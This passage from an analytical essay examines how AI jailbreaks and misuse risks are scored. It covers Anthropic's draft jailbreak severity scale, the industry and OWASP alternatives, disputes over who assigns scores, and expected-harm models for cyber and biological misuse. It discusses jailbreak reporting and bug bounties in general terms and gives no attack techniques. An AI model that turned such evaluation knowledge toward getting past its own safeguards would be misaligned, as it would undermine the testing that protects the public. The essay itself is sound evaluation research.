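Multiplying the scores makes sense because expected harm is a product of several factors. Discoverability affects how many people could try an attack, and ease of weaponization affects how many of them could carry it out. Capability gain and breadth affect how often they succeed and how much damage they do. If each point on each axis tripled the danger, scores of 2, 1, 2 and 1 would multiply it by 3⁶, or 729.

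Parts of the draft fit this reading well. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores 0 for breadth, which is the logarithm of 1. Zero has no logarithm, so a sum of logarithms can't represent a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities. The draft avoids this problem by stopping the scoring when the capability gain is zero.

However, Anthropic calls only the overall levels logarithmic, and only "in spirit". It describes the axes in words, such as "domain-expert-level outputs", without specifying how many times worse one score is than another. Adding the scores is sound only if each extra point multiplies the danger by the same factor on every axis and at every step.

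That is unlikely. A secret technique might be known to one researcher and a public one to 100,000 people. If their scores differed by two points on the discoverability axis, and each point stood for a tripling, the sum would treat a 100,000-fold difference as a ninefold one.

Unequal steps can also hide very dangerous jailbreaks. Here are two invented examples:

| | Narrow jailbreak | Moderate jailbreak |
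|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 0 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Danger if every point triples it | 81 | 81 |
| Danger if the last point of capability gain multiplies it by 100 | 2,700 | 81 |

Both jailbreaks have the same sum, but the narrow one would be about 33 times as dangerous if the last step of capability gain were that large. It could be, since speeding up experts may matter far more than helping beginners. If someone notices the problem, Anthropic's rule for raising a level partly corrects for it by letting raters give a higher level to a jailbreak that produces one extremely dangerous result, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

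The scale also doesn't specify exactly how much severity increases from one level to the next. Three steps separate CJS-1 (Low) from CJS-4 (Critical), so a Critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a Low one if "several times" means three, 125 times if it means five, and 1,000 times if it means ten. An evaluator who used the level numbers as weights would count a Critical jailbreak as only four times as serious as a Low one, far less than Anthropic intends.

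CJS-4 has no upper limit, so it groups together worst cases that differ widely in severity, as GHS Category 1 does for poisons. A jailbreak that helps criminals rob many small firms could get the same level as one that helps them shut down a country's power supply.

### The industry's version and OWASP's system

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

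The Frontier Model Forum's backing could help turn one company's draft into an industry standard, but the standard wouldn't be independent, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models would be among those rated. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published its own framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Companies could agree on a set of axes and still disagree about scores if each rated its own models.

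OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, had already begun a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers weaknesses such as model manipulation, tampering with training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals. Starlog, a website about software projects, says the scale is needed because CVSS doesn't cover some problems well, such as a hiring model that makes biased decisions or an altered image that causes a self-driving car to misread a stop sign.

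Resilient Cyber reports that AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by the time Anthropic made its proposal. Like CVSS, it has an online calculator and produces a numerical score that reflects how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Its designers have connected it to SSVC, the decision tree behind CISA's deadlines. They are starting with the main security risks of autonomous agents.

How a model is deployed matters more when it works as an agent. A jailbreak is much more dangerous on an agent that can change a company's servers than on a shop's customer service chatbot, but none of the four CJS axes measures what the model can access. Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak score should also depend on which systems and data the model has access to, what it can do without approval, and what a successful attack would lead to.

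These are facts about exposure, like the environmental ratings in CVSS, and only the organisation using the model knows most of them. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't do the extra work, since they didn't do it for CVSS.

Adding points for such factors would mislead for the same reason as adding up the steps of an attack. An agent that can act without approval but can't reach anything valuable poses little danger to its owner, yet it would get points for its autonomy.

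### Agreement between raters and outcome tests

No one appears to have published rater-agreement studies or outcome tests for CJS, the Forum's version or AIVSS, partly because these systems are so new. But CVSS was also in use for years before researchers checked how well its scores matched attacks.

The CJS draft's wording may lead raters to disagree about discoverability. A technique gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Both descriptions fit an easy-to-find technique that a researcher has reported privately, so two careful raters could score it at opposite ends of the axis. CVSS raters had similar trouble with malicious PDFs.

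Capability gain may be even harder to score consistently. A CVSS rater can answer most of the base questions from a description of the flaw, but a CJS rater also has to know what scanners, public attack tools and other AI models can do at the time of scoring. A rater who had tested three other models could miss a fourth that already provides the same help. A shared list of comparison tools would reduce this disagreement, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

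One successful test can't settle a jailbreak's breadth score because jailbreaks vary widely in scope. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it works on many different requests, even in unrelated fields. Testing a technique only on hacking tasks doesn't show whether it also works on questions about chemical weapons. CJS scoring doesn't require that information because it covers only cyber misuse, but a company comparing all the jailbreaks of its models would need it.

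Testing the scores against outcomes would require records of which jailbreaks attackers had used and how much harm resulted, but many jailbreak reports stay inside companies. Fixes would also distort the comparison, as laboratory precautions do for microbes, because companies may fix Critical jailbreaks within hours and leave Low ones open for months.

### Disputes over who assigns the scores

For now, developers usually rate the severity of problems reported in their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that companies often use unpublished rules, which differ so much that a top-severity finding at one company might hardly matter to another. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many developers' models before release. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide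 for themselves when to update their safeguards.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for jailbreaks that reveal substantial amounts of harmful information. Anthropic decides which ones qualify by its "sole criteria and discretion", and sets the payment using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave see two reasons for developers to play down a jailbreak report. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and a written record of a serious danger could help someone sue them later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't document a case in which a company knowingly gave a jailbreak too low a score. People who find jailbreaks may also want high scores, which can bring them money and recognition. Confidentiality agreements often prevent them from publishing the evidence, so outsiders can't judge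 who was right about the score.

A published scale would limit this freedom without removing it. Under CJS, a developer can't lower the final level after scoring, but it can choose lower scores. The capability gain score matters especially because a zero there makes every other score irrelevant. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report relies on the same comparison with weaker models, and the rule it later proposed would probably put that report at or near CJS-0. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in it because its model was under suspension.

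Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS as a start and want similar scales for other dangers. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Later, a separate organisation would receive reports, grade them all by one standard and inform every affected company. CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws in a similar way since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released a tool that sends reports about AI systems into its process.

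Resilient Cyber also doubts that a scale run by the companies it rates would be credible, and suggests that OWASP run it instead. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not end it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would go further and have government agencies define hazard levels.

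Outside graders can also be wrong, as CISA apparently was about the curl flaw. Developers and researchers should therefore both be able to appeal a score, and someone else should decide the appeal.

The draft also creates a bad incentive that independent grading wouldn't fix. A technique can score 0 for discoverability when a researcher reports it privately, but it gets full marks once it is public. If a company paid by CJS level, it would pay less for a technique that had been kept secret. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, so they have no financial reason to let a technique leak, but they may still want the higher score.

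## Weighting the same AI capabilities by different rules

Evaluators who agree on every test result can still disagree about which of two AI models is more dangerous if they combine the results by different rules. The following example and its numbers are invented. Models X and Y each have some ability in three dangerous areas. An ability's weight is the extra harm it would cause in a year if a model always succeeded at it.

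| Ability | Extra successful attacks a year | Harm per attack | Weight | Success rate of X | Success rate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | 10,000 | $10,000 | $0.1 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Finding flaws in widely used software | 10 | $100 million | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expert help with dangerous biology | 0.01, or one a century | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If harm rises in proportion to the success rate, the expected harm in billions of dollars a year is:

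X: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.59

Y: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.45

Y is therefore the more dangerous model by this rule. Most of the alternatives disagree:

| Rule | X | Y | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, in billions of dollars | 1.59 | 2.45 | Y |
| Class numbers as weights: phishing 2, software flaws 3, biology 4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | X |
| Weights from the same order, by the formula in CDC's influenza tool | 0.300 | 0.289 | X |
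| Highest class in which the model ever succeeds | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Expected harm from mature abilities only, leaving out biology | 0.59 | 0.45 | X |

The tie also depends on how often a model must succeed before an ability counts. If the minimum is 15% of the time, Y stays in class 4 and X drops to class 3.

### How steep the weights have to be

X's success rate is 0.4 higher than Y's at phishing and 0.1 higher at finding flaws, while Y's is 0.1 higher at biology. Y therefore gets the higher total only if:

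weight of biology > 4 × weight of phishing + weight of software flaws

With weights of 2, 3 and 4, X leads, and the weight on biology would have to rise from 4 to more than 11 for Y to overtake it. Doubling the weight at each step, as Chen and colleagues do for software flaws, gives weights of 1, 2 and 4, and X still leads by 2.3 to 2.1. Tripling it gives 1, 3 and 9, and Y leads by 3.5 to 3.3. When weights rise by a constant factor, Y overtakes X once that factor passes about 2.56.

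Even if experts agree on how to rank the three dangers, the ranking doesn't determine which model is more dangerous, because that depends on the ratios between the weights.

### Which estimate decides the ranking

Expected-harm weights do have ratios, but the estimates behind them may be wrong. This table shows how far each weight could be off, with the other two held fixed, before X became the more dangerous model:

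| Ability | Weight in the example | X is more dangerous if the true weight is | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $0.1 billion | Above $2.25 billion | 22.5 times too low |
| Software flaws | $1 billion | Above $9.6 billion | 9.6 times too low |
| Biology | $10 billion | Below $1.4 billion | About 7 times too high |

The ranking is most sensitive to the biology weight, which is also the hardest to check. Someone who underestimated phishing 22-fold would probably find out from banks and police within a year or two. The ranking changes at a rate of one biological attack every 714 years, but over a human career that rate would be hard to distinguish from one attack a century. A decade without an attack has a probability of about 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one.

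Test results on biology matter just as much. Suppose the evaluator gave each model ten attempts, and X succeeded once and Y twice. One more success in biology would add $1 billion to X's total and put it ahead of Y, at $2.59 billion to $2.45 billion. One more success at phishing would add only $10 million.

Real estimates of rare events can move by this much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers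 and orders.

In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points without the safeguards and 0.1 with them. At the invented harm of $1 trillion per event, the biology weight is $9.5 billion without the safeguards, which makes Y more dangerous, and $1 billion with them, which makes X slightly more dangerous. Subtracting one group's median answers is a crude method, and jailbreak protection would also reduce phishing. Still, the same experts' answers put the weight on both sides of the $1.4 billion line, depending only on what other people did to prevent an attack.

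### An expected-harm model for cyberattacks

The main rival to borrowed severity scores is to estimate the harm directly. Anterola and colleagues propose this as a common basis for companies' thresholds on misuse. For each kind of attack, they calculate expected harm as attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would happen anyway and add up the kinds of attack:

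Added harm = Σ (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

Finally, they multiply the result by a number, s, that depends on how the company releases the model. For public access through the developer's servers, s is 1.

For example, their phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, adding $19.2 billion. This assumes that the original attempts still succeed 10% of the time. If their success rate also rose to 12%, the added harm would be $35.2 billion.

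Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview comes to $67.9 billion a year with public access. The other release conditions give very different totals:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier, s | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
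| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier varies because vetting excludes amateurs more easily than it excludes spies who can pose as legitimate customers. CVSS base scores and toxicity classes have no such multiplier, although exposure can matter far more than the difference between two models. Here, restricting a model to vetted customers cuts the harm about 200-fold.

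Anterola and colleagues say their inputs are illustrative "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions, and they have no source for the release multipliers. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure in the model rises or falls with the estimate.

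The total also changes little with the success rate in a simulated attack, the only input that testers measured. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. This threefold difference changes the total only from $55.9 billion to $67.9 billion, because 73% of the larger figure comes from phishing and other common crime, for which Anterola and colleagues assumed the success rates. When they estimated the chance of completing such an attack by multiplying the chances of its stages, they got 8.4%, compared with 60% in the simulation. They do not resolve this sevenfold gap. In the example of X and Y, a sevenfold error in the biology estimate would be about enough to change the ranking.

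The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added common crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Anterola and colleagues make strong claims about only one comparison. With public access, the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion. This seems fairly safe, since it would be wrong only if the central estimate were 68 times too high. But their proposed cyber threshold doesn't use the dollar figures. A model would cross it by completing the simulated attack often enough that a statistical lower bound on its success rate was above zero. They chose this wording to keep the result from depending on one lucky attempt, but a single success always puts that bound above zero.

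Subtracting a baseline will probably become harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that attacks without advanced AI will be increasingly difficult to find. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did.

### No number for biology

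Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but don't calculate a total. The number of attempted sophisticated biological attacks is close to zero, so nobody has observed how often attempts succeed, and the harm is hypothetical. They also found no test that covers the whole process, still separates strong models from weak ones, and has been checked by independent groups. Experts can make careful guesses at each stage, but there is no record of attacks to check those guesses against.

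This is a reasonable decision, but it leaves out biology, the term that decides the ranking of X and Y. Publishing a total without biology effectively gives it a weight of zero, as EPA does with chemicals that lack toxicity data, and makes X appear more dangerous. Leaving out immature capabilities has the same effect. A partial discount for immaturity could also change the ranking, since the two models tie when biology keeps 14% of its weight. Technology readiness levels don't determine how large that discount should be.

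The evaluator could instead report that Y is more dangerous if the biology weight exceeds $1.4 billion, and that X is more dangerous otherwise. This doesn't require a point estimate, and experts might find it easier to say whether they think the weight is above $1.4 billion than to agree on a number.

### Scoring a model's written instructions

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, do put numbers on biological and chemical attacks. They ask an AI model for instructions, split the answer into steps and estimate the chance that each step would work. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attempt succeeds:

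P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Score per attempt = P × average casualties in past attacks

Yearly score = score per attempt × attempts a year

To estimate the chance of success at a step, a program turns the step's wording into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the 20 most similar items in a collection of earlier results, and uses the success rate on those items. The "Monte Carlo" in the name refers to simulating many attempts at random and averaging the outcomes, which lets the evaluator weight each simulated success by its casualties.

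The method is automatic, so evaluators could apply it to every new model, and the result is in a unit that anyone can understand. But small errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If the program estimates an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps and the real chance is 70%, it calculates a 10.7% chance of overall success instead of 2.8%. Kim and Potluri argue that deviations of about 10% in the steps change the score by only about 1%, but their derivation covers a different case, in which the steps vary around a correct average.

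They compared the program's estimates with those of two annotators with PhD-level training. For one weapon, the program estimated a 1.18% chance of success and the annotators estimated 16.5%, 14 times as high. For another, the program estimated 0.82% and the annotators 0.5%. If the annotators were right, the program's estimate was too low in one case and too high in the other, so no single correction would fix both.

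A bigger problem with the yearly score is that Kim and Potluri set the number of attempts at 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017. This assumes that every one of those killers would have followed the AI's instructions instead. The formula also has no baseline, so it counts harm that a person could have done with a textbook. And it assumes that the attacker can't check the model's answers or ask again, which would make the score too low for a persistent attacker.

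Kim and Potluri call the score an order-of-magnitude estimate but suggest that it is still reliable for judging safety measures, because it always rises when the steps become more likely to work. This defence is fair when an evaluator compares two versions of a model on the same weapon, since the casualty figure and the number of attempts then cancel out. It doesn't extend to comparing two models that are each better at a different weapon.

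### Errors that people can find

The best argument for explicit estimates is that others can show them to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), whose method Anterola and colleagues adapted, contrasts a forecast that AI will multiply cybercrime losses by ten with a forecast that it will raise them "significantly". If losses stay flat, the first forecast was wrong and its makers have to look for the mistake. The second forecast is much harder to refute.

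They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model of a cyberattack, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a security expert, who objected to all three. One expert is very little evidence, but nobody could run the same test on a rating of High, because a reviewer can't tell which estimate is behind it.

Some forecasts about AI and biology can already be checked against results. Most people in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute later asked people to predict the results of a laboratory trial in which novices used AI models from mid-2025, apparently the trial that Musheno describes. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters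 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, generalists with strong forecasting records were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak.

Their estimates also moved much closer together, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the agreement may have come from copying.

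### False precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, and readers may forget the warnings around it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine detailed models of cyberattacks and advises against using the models' exact numbers for decisions. Nine security experts estimated the inputs for one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company, and an AI model answered the same questions while playing five invented experts.

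The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times smaller. In the finished model, the increase in harm due to AI was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the AI's.

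In two of the other models, AI appeared to reduce the harm from attacks, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Those ranges cut off the rare, very costly outcomes, which lowered the average. The researchers could trace this error only because they had recorded every input, and someone who saw only the final figure would have no reason to suspect it.

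Simulated experts can also make a question seem more settled than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The middle 90% of AI models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while those of 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. An evaluator who polled only AI models would report a narrow range and wrongly treat the similarity of their answers as a sign of knowledge.

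Many models also treat their inputs as independent because estimating every connection would take too much work. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. In cybercrime, a higher chance of success probably attracts more attackers. If AI doubles the chance of success and this doubles the number of attempts, the harm quadruples, and a model that holds attempts fixed gives only half the true total.

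Even with better data, an expected value would treat a certain loss of $10 billion every year as equal to a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion. A government might reasonably fear the second far more, because a country can recover from a steady loss more easily than from a collapse. This is Wall's question about how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes. An evaluator can give extra weight to catastrophes, but choosing that weight is again a judgment.

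### The case for ordinal scores

Ordinal scores avoid some of these problems. Experts who would never agree on the yearly number of biological attacks may easily agree that biology belongs in a higher class than phishing. A small company can apply the classes without a team of forecasters, and readers are unlikely to mistake "class 4" for a count of deaths. A ranking may be enough if the only purpose is to decide which ability to examine first.

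Adding up the classes is a problem because the total then depends on estimates that nobody made on purpose. With weights of 2, 3 and 4, biology counts twice as much as phishing. If phishing would cause $0.1 billion of harm a year, biology would cause $0.2 billion, which at $1 trillion per attack means one attack every 5,000 years. Few members of the panel would sign a statement saying that, but they would have committed themselves to it by agreeing on the class numbers.

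A compromise is to use bands that each cover a stated range of harm. Murray and colleagues describe such a method by Wisakanto and colleagues, with severity and likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. In the example, bands in steps of ten would put phishing at $0.1 billion, software flaws at $1 billion and biology at $10 billion, so Y would rank as more dangerous. Moving biology down one band would rank X as more dangerous, by 0.69 to 0.65. Experts who can't say which of the two bands is right for biology would then know they can't yet rank the models.
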